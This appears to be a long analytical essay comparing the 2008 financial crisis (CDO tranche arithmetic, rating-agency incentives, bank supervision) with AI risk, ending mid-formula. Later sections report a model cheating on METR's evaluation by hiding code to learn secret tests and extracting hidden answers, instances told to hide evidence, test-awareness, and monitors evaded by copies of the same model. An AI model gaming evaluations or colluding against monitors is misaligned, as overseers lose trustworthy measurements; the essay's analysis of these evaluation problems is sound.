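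A larger gap in the study, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that these managers were not subprime borrowers. Their home purchases are evidence of what they thought about house prices, while the emails calling mortgage securities garbage, which emerged in lawsuits, are about loan quality. A trader could think the loans in a security were terrible and still think a house in a rich suburb was a good investment. Cheng and colleagues also point out that those emails came mostly from people who worked on CDOs and rarely from top executives.

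Chief executives had more at stake. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested the popular view that bosses chased short-term bonuses because they would not suffer from later losses. Across 95 American banks, they found no sign that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives had more of their own wealth tied to the share price, and some sign that these banks did worse. A stake one standard deviation larger (a typical difference between banks) went with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007 and 2008. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses did not do worse either.

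The median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay. Chief executives did not sell off their holdings as the crisis approached, and they lost very large sums. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the executives took risks they expected to benefit shareholders and were surprised by the crisis.

This is good evidence against the idea that chief executives knew their banks were about to fail, but weaker evidence against competitive pressure. Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge that, if the stock market overvalues short-term growth, chief executives might have expanded in subprime because they feared losing their jobs otherwise. A chief executive whose interests match the shareholders' may also take risks that are bad for everyone else, because shareholders keep the gains while depositors' insurers and taxpayers cover some of the worst losses.

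In *Bank Executive Compensation and Capital Requirements Reform*, Bhagat and Bolton (2011) studied the 14 largest US financial institutions from 2000 to 2008. They blame pay schemes for excessive risk-taking and reject the conclusion that the risk was unforeseen. According to the Canadian magazine Maclean's (*another ceo scandal*), they found that chief executives were 30 times more likely to sell their bank's shares than to buy them, and that these executives had earned $649 million more than their shares lost in 2008.

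Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked for unusual selling just before and during the crisis, while Bhagat and Bolton counted sales over the whole boom. Anyone who gets a lot of their pay in shares will sell more often than they buy, in any industry, so the 30-to-1 ratio is weak evidence that these executives foresaw a crash. The $649 million is more interesting, because executives who have already taken out more than they stand to lose have less reason to look hard for trouble, even if they don't secretly expect any.

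### The case for mistaken belief

In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), Foote, Gerardi and Willen, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta, put house prices at the centre of the crisis. They wanted to refute the account in which insiders deceived both borrowers and investors.

They examine the idea that lenders lured borrowers with low payments that later jumped. Of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, 84 percent were making the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan, and only 12 percent were paying more. They also argue that sellers of mortgage securities gave investors a great deal of information, and that investors used it and analyzed the risk accurately. The firms in the middle kept large amounts of this risk, and their losses nearly brought down the financial system.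 Some of the biggest winners, such as the hedge fund managers John Paulson and Michael Burry, had little or no earlier experience of mortgages.

Optimism about prices can explain lending that looks reckless now. Suppose a lender advances $190,000 on a $200,000 house and expects prices to rise 10 percent a year. By that forecast, the house should be worth $220,000 a year later, well above the loan, so the lender has little reason to ask about the borrower's income. If prices fall 10 percent instead, the house is worth $180,000 and selling it won't cover the loan, so repayment depends on income the lender never checked.

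Foote and colleagues' evidence is stronger against deception than against racing, because a lender can be open with investors and still follow competitors into loans it dislikes. They also leave the mistaken belief unexplained, saying that economists have no reliable theory of why such optimism breaks out. They concede that securitisation may have allowed speculation on a scale that a simpler financial system could not have supported.

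### Whether risk management mattered

If everyone shared the same mistake about house prices, a strong risk department should have made little difference. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested this on 72 listed bank holding companies (parent companies that own banks), which held 78 percent of US banking assets at the end of 2007. From company filings they built an index out of six facts:

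- whether the company had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance;
- whether the committee met more often than average.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger by tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had 10.64 percent lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, so an average fall of 10 percent would instead be about 9 percent. These banks also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of the effects, because a simple comparison of banks can't allow for every difference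 between them.

The main difficulty is that a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and hire strong risk staff, in which case the staff deserve less of the credit. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. Banks with high tail risk in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in later years and did not strengthen it more than other banks did, which suggests that each bank's approach to risk was fairly fixed. But when they followed each bank from 1995 to 2010, a risk function one standard deviation stronger in one year still went with about 13 percent lower tail risk in the next.

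Banks with stronger risk functions at first appeared to hold fewer private mortgage securities, but the link disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli controlled more fully for bank size, so they did not show that risk officers kept their banks out of subprime. Their sample also leaves out Lehman and Bear Stearns, which were not bank holding companies. Having a chief risk officer was not enough to protect a bank, since only 40 percent of the banks had one in 1994 but all of them did by 2008.

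### What each explanation can absorb

Of these findings, the one about new lenders best fits the explanation that lenders saw the danger and raced anyway. The managers' home purchases fit it only if the managers distrusted the loans but trusted the housing market. That chief executives kept their shares is harder to explain this way, unless they thought they would lose their jobs by holding back and hoped to get out in time.

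Mistaken belief easily explains the homes, the shares and the losses of the firms in the middle. It doesn't easily explain the jump at 620, because borrowers on either side of the line faced the same housing market, but this objection fails if Bubb and Kaufman are right about the guidelines. It also doesn't easily explain the differences between banks, unless the better risk departments formed more accurate beliefs. That is possible, since staff at some of the firms that supervisors questioned in 2007 had raised concerns more than a year earlier.

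The evidence suggests that most of the people involved acted on mistaken beliefs about house prices. There is little evidence that bankers commonly foresaw the crash and carried on for fear of their rivals, although a few, such as Killinger at Washington Mutual, did suspect a bubble. Competition and easy sales probably did make lenders careless about individual loans.

The two explanations also overlap, because changed incentives can lead to mistaken beliefs. Rajan, Seru and Vig, in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied subprime mortgages securitised between 1997 and 2006. As securitisation grew, the interest rate on a new loan depended more on facts that fit on a form, such as the credit score, and less on what a lender might learn by asking more. A default model fitted to data from the early years then predicted too few defaults later, especially among borrowers whose forms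 left out the most. Somebody who relied on that model could sincerely believe the loans were safe, and would be wrong because lenders' incentives had changed. Cheng and colleagues likewise accept that badly designed pay may distort what people believe, and their tests can't separate this from an innocent mistake.

### What follows for AI

The two explanations call for different remedies. If AI developers see the danger but continue because each fears losing to the others, a binding rule on all of them would help, and they might welcome it because each could slow down without falling behind. If they underestimate the danger, they will see the same rule as pointless, and a regulator who shares their optimism will make it too weak.

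One popular remedy for 2008 requires lenders to keep part of the risk of some of the loans they make, but Foote and colleagues argue that a lender who expects house prices to rise will gladly keep it. Making AI developers pay for the harm they cause has the same limit, because a company that sincerely thinks a disaster is very unlikely will barely change its plans. If developers are mistaken in this way, independent measurement matters more than incentives. Independent measurement can also fail, since academic economists, who had no mortgages to sell, could not say at the peak of the boom whether prices were about to fall. Foote and colleagues therefore advise governments to build a housing finance system that can survive large price swings nobody predicted. The equivalent for AI would be safeguards that still work if the capability evaluations are wrong.

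Many AI executives, unlike the bankers, have described the danger in public. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Killinger expressed his worry about a bubble in an email to his own risk officer. If we take the AI executives at their word, their industry is closer than banking was to a race in which the competitors recognise the danger, and the case for a common rule is stronger than it would have been in 2006.

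AI executives' warnings about their technology are weaker evidence than they look. A bank that called its own assets dangerous could have started a run on itself within days. An AI company faces no comparable penalty, and a warning about how powerful its products may become can even attract investors. An executive who believes that AI in general might be catastrophic can also be far too confident in the company's own system and tests, and so misjudge the risk of its next release.

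There is also no good way to repeat the study of home purchases with AI researchers. A trader who expected house prices to collapse could sell a house, but an AI researcher who expects a catastrophe cannot get protection from it by selling anything. Selling company shares would mostly reveal doubts about profits. Outsiders will have to infer what AI companies believe from how they treat their own safety rules when those rules become expensive to follow.

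A common rule would still need good measurement, because a limit on dangerous systems applies only once someone has established that a system is dangerous. The failure of the loan-default model illustrates a risk here. An evaluation that works well while little depends on it may become unreliable once a company must pass it to release a product, since the company then has a reason to train its systems for the test.

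## The arithmetic of opaque securities, and what is opaque in an AI system

The loan-default model that failed before 2008 estimated the chance that one borrower would stop paying. Anyone who bought a slice of a pool of loans also needed to know how likely many borrowers were to stop paying at the same time. A borrower's file isn't enough to work that out, because it depends on house prices and jobs across the country. An example small enough to work by hand, adapted from *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009), illustrates how much this affects the risk of a slice.

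### Two loans and two slices

Suppose a bank pools two loans, each with a 90 percent chance of paying back $1 and a 10 percent chance of paying nothing. It then sells two tranches of $1 each. The junior tranche takes the first dollar of loss, so it fails if either loan defaults. The senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, both loans survive with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so the junior tranche fails 19 percent of the time. The senior tranche fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, so the bank has made a fairly safe security out of two risky loans.

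If both borrowers work at the same factory and will default only if it closes, their loans always default together. Each tranche then fails 10 percent of the time, so the senior tranche is no safer than the junior one. The two failure rates still add up to 20 percent, because correlation, the tendency of defaults to happen together, does not change the total loss that investors should expect. But as correlation rises, risk moves from the junior tranche to the senior one, whose buyer accepted a lower return to avoid it.

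Most real pairs of loans fall somewhere between defaulting independently and always defaulting together. If p is each loan's chance of default and r is the correlation, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together), the chance that both loans default, causing the senior tranche to fail, is p² + r × p(1 − p). With p at 10 percent, the senior tranche fails 2.8 percent of the time if r is 0.2 and 6.4 percent of the time if r is 0.6. An investor could not tell these two cases apart by reading both loan files.

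A tranche that fails 19 percent of the time is hard to sell. So the bank takes the junior tranches from two independent pairs of loans, pools them and slices the pool again. The new senior tranche fails only if both junior tranches fail, which happens 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.61 percent, of the time. Banks made CDOs in roughly this way. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission quotes a banker who said Wall Street had "created the investor" for the unpopular middle slices of mortgage pools, and notes that most of the resulting CDO tranches got the top rating.

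The calculation depends on the 10 percent default rate being right. If the loans actually default 20 percent of the time, still independently, the junior tranche fails 36 percent of the time and the senior tranche 4 percent. Doubling the default rate makes the senior tranche four times as likely to fail. The senior tranche of the re-sliced security now fails 12.96 percent of the time. Its buyer thought it was nearly three times as safe as an ordinary loan, but it is riskier than an ordinary loan was supposed to be. The calculation depends just as much on the two pairs of loans being independent. If the two junior tranches always failed together, the re-sliced senior tranche would fail 19 percent of the time even with the loans defaulting at 10 percent, so the second round of slicing would give its buyer no added protection.

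### Forty pools of a hundred bonds

Coval and colleagues ran the same experiment with a more realistic scale, the one rating agencies apply to bonds. It runs from AAA down to C. BBB is the lowest investment grade, and investors call anything below it junk. In Fitch's record of corporate bonds, yearly default rates across the ten investment grades (counting pluses and minuses) range only from 0.02 percent to 0.75 percent, so an agency needs a very precise estimate to tell one grade from another.

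Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years and paid back half its value if it did. The correlation between bonds was 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools. Each pool was divided into a junior tranche, which took losses up to 6 percent of the pool, a middle tranche, which took losses from 6 to 12 percent, and a senior tranche, which took the rest. Each default cost half a bond, so the junior tranche absorbed the first 12 defaults and the middle tranche the next 12. On average, only five bonds defaulted. The senior tranche, 88 percent of the pool, was rated AAA, and the middle tranche just reached BBB. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches and sliced them at the same points. The new middle and senior tranches were both rated AAA, so 94 percent of a pool of barely investment-grade securities now had the best rating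 available.

They then changed the assumptions and rated everything again. The table gives some of their results, without the pluses and minuses.

| Tranche | As first assumed | Bonds default 7.5% | Bonds default 10% | Bonds default 12.5% | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool, middle | BBB | B | CCC | CC | B |
| Original pool, senior | AAA | AAA | A | BBB | BBB |
| Re-sliced, middle | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale | C |
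| Re-sliced, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B | AAA |

The senior tranche of an original pool loses its rating here but hardly any of its value. Its expected payoff falls by about 0.01 percent when the bonds' default rate doubles to 10 percent, and Coval and colleagues thought that only an economic catastrophe could do it serious harm. The re-sliced middle tranche loses half its expected payoff under the same change. The tranche in the bottom row is perhaps the most troubling. It keeps its AAA rating when the default rate doubles but drops deep into junk when the rate goes slightly higher, so an analyst who tested it against a doubling would have found nothing wrong.

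Coval and colleagues simulated bonds rather than mortgages, with numbers chosen to resemble typical deals rather than any particular market. They assumed that defaults in different pools were independent, which favored the re-sliced securities. Real mortgage pools held loans from the same regions and years, and all of them depended on house prices. Large-scale subprime lending was also new, so there was little history on which to base estimates. Yet by Moody's count, the share of CDOs built from other sliced-up assets rose from 2.6 percent in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006.

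Pooling has another effect, which a rating does not measure. In a large pool, one borrower's illness or divorce hardly matters, and the remaining risk is that the whole economy gets worse. Senior tranches therefore tend to fail at the same time as one another and as the banks that hold them, whereas a corporate bond with the same rating might fail because one company made a bad product. Coval and colleagues compare buying a senior tranche to selling insurance against an economic disaster. They argue that investors did this without knowing it and charged too little.

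The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) began mass downgrades in July 2007 and eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on mortgage securities and CDOs to junk. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz count more than 2,000 downgrades of structured securities in November 2007 alone, 500 of them by more than ten steps, and more than 11,000 downgrades of AAA securities over the whole episode. Coval and colleagues report that 27 of 30 AAA tranches in CDOs that Merrill Lynch sold in 2007 ended up as junk. A tranche cut to junk may still pay in full, but prices fell too. By August 2008, an index of 20 mortgage securities rated BBB in early 2007 stood at about 5 cents on the dollar.

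### How the seller's fee could bend a rating

Honest analysts could have made all these errors, but whether the errors were honest is disputed, because under issuer-pays the agencies depended on the banks for their fees. According to a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three big agencies' yearly revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, and most of the increase came from complex securities. In 2006 Moody's earned 44 percent of its revenue from rating them, more than from its traditional business of rating company bonds.

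The rating process gave banks plenty of influence without anybody having to ask for a favour. Griffin and Tang (2009) describe it in a working paper. The sale documents for a CDO typically required an AAA rating for the top tranche before the sale could go ahead. The agencies gave banks free use of their rating software, so a bank could test different structures and see the probable rating before it applied. If the bank and the agency could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee and take the deal to another agency.

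Most of the evidence that this mattered comes from one set of records. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examines 916 CDOs rated by a leading agency. It compares the share of each CDO that the agency's main model would have allowed to be AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA. In the working paper version, these shares average 63.4 percent and 75.5 percent, a difference of about $60 million of extra AAA securities on a $500 million CDO. The agency added the most AAA to the fifth of CDOs that scored lowest on its model, for which the model allowed 42.6 percent and the agency gave 69.4 percent.

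An agency may have good reasons to depart from its model, such as an experienced manager or an insurance policy on the deal. Griffin and Tang tested the reasons agencies usually gave, which explained almost none of the pattern. The CDOs that received the largest adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades, although they should have held up better if the adjustments had reflected real knowledge. Griffin and Tang also found that, before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA tranches met only the agency's own standard for AA, one grade lower. From both problems, they concluded that the average AAA tranche had about as much protection as a BBB rating called for. They could not rule out that the agency had relied on something they had not measured, and their data come from one agency.

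*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) comes closer to testing motive by comparing two departments of one agency that had different financial incentives. One rated new deals, and the other monitored deals after the sale. The staff who rated new deals used more favourable assumptions, and the CDOs that benefited most were more likely to be downgraded later. Neither changes in the loans nor the time between the two departments' reports explained the gap. It is also hard to blame shared optimism about house prices, because both departments worked for the same firm.

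### Competition among the raters

Many politicians and fund managers wanted more competition among rating agencies, on the theory that investors would reward the most accurate one. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this theory on ordinary corporate bonds. Fitch, long a distant third in that market, issued less than one in ten ratings in a typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, so the effects of competition could be compared across industries.

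Where Fitch gained market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less informative. Companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Becker and Milbourn suggest that agencies protect their reputations to secure future profits, and that competition reduces those profits. They also raise the possibility that companies shopped around for the most favorable rating.

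The agencies argued the opposite, citing their reputations. S&P reportedly told a stock analyst in 2007 that its reputation mattered more than its revenue, because nobody would pay for ratings that investors had stopped believing. Some academic work supports them. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used the same measure, Fitch's market share, and found that its link to higher ratings disappeared after controlling for hidden differences between industries that might both attract Fitch and raise ratings. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to deal with this problem, partly by predicting Fitch's later growth from its position in 1995, so the question is still open for company bonds. For government bonds between 2000 and 2016, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that ratings from Moody's and S&P rose after Fitch gained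 share, but fell after a smaller competitor, DBRS, did.

None of these tests looked at CDOs, where the seller usually had more control over the product than a company has over its own finances. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that an agency adjusted its CDO ratings upwards when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This is the closest parallel in the ratings business to the race between AI developers. Benmelech and Dlugosz offer weaker evidence of ratings shopping. They found that tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded. In Griffin and Tang's sample, ratings from several agencies made no clear difference once the year of issue was taken into account.

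After the crash, the rating agencies said they had made the same mistake as everyone else. One of them, quoted by HousingWire, said its downgrades reflected a collapse in credit quality and had not caused it, and that "like many others" it had not foreseen the housing downturn. S&P's president told Congress that the SEC had found no sign of S&P compromising its standards to please clients. The SEC had reviewed more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the most famous, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it." Griffin and Tang therefore thought the documents broadly supported S&P's claim.

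A phone call in March 2007 gives the defence some support. Coval and colleagues reprint an account of it by Robert Rodriguez, who ran the investment firm First Pacific Advisors. One of his colleagues asked Fitch what its mortgage model assumed, and Fitch said it assumed that house prices would keep rising by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years. If prices fell by 1 or 2 percent a year for a long time, Fitch said, the model would break down completely and the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. Fitch's staff don't seem to have been hiding the assumption, since they explained it when asked. Most investors had apparently not asked, nor had the regulators who used these ratings to set banks' capital requirements.

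The rating agencies made the common mistake about house prices, and the sellers' fees probably made them less keen to look for it. The within-agency comparison is the best reason to think the fees mattered, because the agencies' defence does not obviously explain it.

### What could be calculated

Griffin and Tang (2009) also built a simple simulation that used only average figures for each CDO's assets, such as their credit quality and how correlated the agency thought they were. Its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the agency's model, so the official calculation could be roughly reproduced without seeing the individual assets. The final ratings could not, because the agency's model output had a correlation of only 0.49 with the share actually rated AAA. Much of the opacity lay in adjustments the agency made after running the model.

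A CDO was opaque mainly because few people examined it and those who did lacked some of the information. With the loan files and the rules for sharing out losses, an analyst could work out what each tranche would pay if house prices fell 20 percent, using tedious but ordinary arithmetic. Even full disclosure would not have let anyone calculate whether prices would fall.

A large language model consists of an enormous number of numerical settings called parameters, which training adjusts gradually to improve its output. The developer has every parameter and can compute the system's response to any particular input, but nobody can yet use the parameters to establish general facts about its behaviour, such as that it will never help anyone make a nerve agent. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, but not well enough to replace testing. Requiring banks to publish their loan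 files would have let outsiders check a rating, whereas requiring developers to publish their parameters would let outsiders run more tests but also give the system to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

Developers and regulators therefore rely on capability evaluations, which have trouble with rare events, just as AAA ratings did. If a system does something dangerous in none of 1,000 test runs, the true rate could still be about 0.3 percent, by the statistical "rule of three". At that rate, a system used a million times a day would do it 3,000 times a day. The rate could be higher still if the tests don't resemble real use.

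The arithmetic of correlation applies quite directly to AI. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and uses a separate monitor to catch any it accepts, and each safeguard misses 10 percent. If the misses are independent, 1 percent of dangerous requests get past both, as with the senior tranche of two independent loans. If the monitor is a copy of the same model, a request that gets past one may well get past the other, and the figure could be close to 10 percent. The copies might even help each other. The incidents OpenAI reported from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it tested in 2026, included attempts to instruct another instance to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

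### METR's three answers

Those incidents appear in an evaluation of the model that METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, published in June. METR mainly wanted to measure the model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To find this, METR gives a system software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person would need, and fits a curve to the results. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the time horizon is measured in human working time, not how long the system runs. The evaluation used more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

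GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests were, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (nearly six years of full-time work).

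Suppose that a system tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate on long tasks is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if the cheated tasks are left out. Since the time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 percent, the scoring rule decides whether these tasks fall above or below it. Long tasks are also the scarcest in METR's test, and leaving out the cheated attempts removed all of the data on several of them. An estimate of 71 or 270 hours comes from extending the curve far beyond the longest task in the test.

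METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded, from long-term trends and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far ahead of other leading systems and could not fully automate AI research. That judgment is reasonable, but it rests partly on figures from the company under evaluation and partly on the assumption that a long-term trend will continue, as Fitch assumed for house prices.

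The correlation assumption concerned a fact about the world that the crash eventually revealed, even if nobody knew it in 2006. The cheating rule is different because there may be no correct way to score cheating; the answer depends on what the tester is worried about. A company that wants to know whether the system can do honest engineering should count cheating as failure. Someone who fears a system that breaks through security controls should pay attention to the cheating, since finding the hole in a test takes skill. METR also says that cheating rates probably depend on the wording of the instructions, so another tester could get different numbers.

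METR handled this better than the rating agencies handled their adjustments. It published all three results, the reasons they differed and the rule it would normally use, whereas an investor in 2006 got only the final rating. METR compares less well on independence. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says that they checked for confidential information and that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also says that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. A developer can influence an evaluator's work by controlling access, even if it pays the evaluator nothing.

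### Tests that the subject can recognise

A mortgage security cannot detect that someone is rating it. The banks knew their deals were being rated and used the agencies' software to design ones that would pass, but modeling a loan did not change whether it would default. Nothing about the loan would be hidden from an analyst who had the right data.

AI systems may be less passive than securities. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported models whose written reasoning mentions that a task looks like a test. METR saw a good deal of this in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about METR's evaluation environment. This does not prove that the model behaved differently as a result. Many test tasks do look artificial, and a capable system could notice that just by reading its instructions carefully.

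If a model behaved better when it recognised a test, the measured rate of harm could be far too low. Suppose it does something harmful in 2 percent of real tasks, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises 90 percent of tests. Evaluators would measure a rate of 0.2 percent, a tenth of the real one. Running more tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in the wrong number. With a CDO, more loan data would at least have moved the estimate towards the truth.

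METR finds the model's open cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI noticed and reported them, which suggests that it would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR says it might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Low defaults misled investors in the same way before 2007. Defaults were low mainly because house prices were rising, and Coval and colleagues think this gave people little reason to question the ratings.

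Two of OpenAI's practices can make this less likely, and METR approves of both. OpenAI does not train the model against its own written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions, and it monitors how staff use the model inside the company. But METR thinks the usual pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether training has made a model safer or only better at evading the monitors. An outside evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out, which METR did not have under this agreement.

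## Supervisors and the banks' own risk models

Bank supervisors had the access that METR lacked. Examiners from the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the OTS could read any loan file they asked for, and at the largest banks they worked on site all year. They could order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers, but the dangerous lending continued.

People often blend several explanations for why supervision failed. In some parts of the market, no agency had the authority to act. In others, an agency had the authority but did not use it. Some agencies did act, but they relied on measurements from the firms they supervised. These failures need different remedies. A new law will not help if an agency ignores the laws it already has, and a determined regulator with bad numbers will go after the wrong banks.

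### Powers that went unused

In 1994 Congress told the Federal Reserve to prohibit unfair and deceptive mortgage lending by all lenders, including the independent mortgage companies that no federal agency examined. In 2001 the Federal Reserve's board extended special protections to more high-cost loans. Lenders then set their rates and fees just below the new thresholds, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that by late 2005 the rules covered only about 1 percent of subprime loans. The board waited until July 2008 to require lenders to check that subprime borrowers could afford their loans, and it gave them until October 2009 to comply, by which time subprime lending had almost ceased.

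Edward Gramlich, who chaired the board's consumer affairs committee, had wanted to act much earlier. Around 2000 he suggested to the chairman, Alan Greenspan, that Federal Reserve examiners inspect the mortgage subsidiaries of bank holding companies. Greenspan opposed this, and Gramlich did not take it to the full board. Greenspan thought there were too many lenders to inspect properly, and that a dishonest one could use a clean inspection as a government seal of approval. The second worry is reasonable, but the board could have written lending rules without inspecting anybody. Greenspan's successor, Ben Bernanke, later told the Commission that not acting on mortgages was the Federal Reserve's most severe failure of the crisis.

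American banks can also choose their regulator through the type of charter they hold. The OCC and the OTS were funded by fees from the banks they supervised, so each lost income when a bank left. Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, owned a national bank supervised by the OCC, while the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. In late 2006 Countrywide applied to turn the bank into a savings bank. The OTS approved the change in March 2007 and took over supervision of both the bank and its parent. Former Countrywide executives later said that OTS officials had presented their agency as less antagonistic. The switch shows that a strict supervisor could lose a large customer to a more lenient one, though it can't explain Countrywide's losses, because the company had made most of its bad loans under its old supervisors.

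The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) depended heavily on Washington Mutual, whose payments made up 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue from 2003 to 2008. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that OTS examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008. Their superiors accepted the bank's promises to fix them, and until February 2008 the agency gave Washington Mutual the second-best grade on its five-step scale of financial health. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which would have to cover insured deposits if the bank failed, asked to send in its own examiners, but the OTS resisted. In an email, OTS director John Reich called the bank's chief executive, Kerry Killinger, "my largest constituent".

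The examiners did their job, but their superiors did not follow through, much as managers at Lehman raised the limits that their risk staff calculated. Some regulators' reliance on fees from the banks they supervised probably made this worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Federal Reserve does not rely on such fees and was just as slow to act on mortgages.

### Powers that were missing

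The law on derivatives that firms traded privately with one another had a gap. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a paper on whether these contracts needed more regulation, without proposing any rules. On the same day Greenspan, the SEC's chairman Arthur Levitt and Robert Rubin, then Treasury secretary, issued a joint statement of grave concern. They feared that merely raising the question would cast doubt on whether existing contracts worth trillions of dollars were legally enforceable.

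That September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which held enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together 14 banks and securities firms that put in about $3.6 billion. Congress nevertheless barred the CFTC from acting for several months, and in December 2000 it exempted most private derivatives from regulation by the CFTC or the SEC. The Commission reported that their face value grew from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. Face value greatly overstates what anyone could lose, but no regulator had complete information about who owed what to whom.

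Nobody can know whether Born's questions would have led to rules that stopped AIG, though a requirement to set money aside against each promise would have made AIG's business much less attractive. AIG is the clearest case of regulators lacking a power they needed, but it also had a supervisor that did not use the power it had. The OTS oversaw AIG's parent company because AIG owned a small savings bank. In March 2009 the agency's acting director, Scott Polakoff, told senators that the OTS should have stopped AIG from writing these contracts years earlier.

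### Rajan's warning

Officials had also heard a good account of what might go wrong. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented the paper *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* at the Federal Reserve's yearly conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The conference that year celebrated Greenspan's long chairmanship. Rajan's answer to the question in his title was a qualified yes.

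Rajan argued that investors encourage two habits by judging fund managers against one another. The first is taking a risk that pays a little extra in most years and loses a great deal in a rare bad one, because the extra return looks like skill until the bad year comes. Buyers of senior tranches took this kind of risk. The second is buying what everyone else buys, because a manager who loses money alongside the rest can blame the market. If both habits are common, many institutions will hold the same hidden risk at once. Rajan also doubted that selling loans had made banks safer, since they kept some of the most complicated risks. He warned that in a crisis banks might stop lending to one another.

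Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the basic premise of Rajan's paper largely misguided. He compared finance to transport, where faster travel brings occasional terrible crashes but still leaves people better off. Donald Kohn, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, defended Greenspan's view that new financial products had spread risk to those best able to bear it. The economist Alan Blinder was one of the few who spoke up for Rajan.

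Rajan did not forecast a date or the size of any losses, and he did not single out subprime mortgages. A supervisor who agreed with him would have had to restrain banks based on an argument, at a time when loan losses were low and banks reported plenty of capital. By then, supervisors in many countries were preparing to let banks estimate for themselves how much capital they needed.

### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

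The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the major economies, sets standards that each country then writes into its own law. Its first agreement, in 1988, set crude capital requirements. A bank had to fund at least 8 percent of an ordinary company loan with capital, 4 percent of a home loan, and none of a loan to a rich country's government. The requirement for a company loan was the same whether the borrower was a giant, stable company or a struggling restaurant.

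Under Basel II, which the Committee agreed in 2004, a bank could ask its supervisor for permission to use its own estimates of default. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the reasoning behind the formula that turns the estimate into capital:

K = [LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD × LGD] × m

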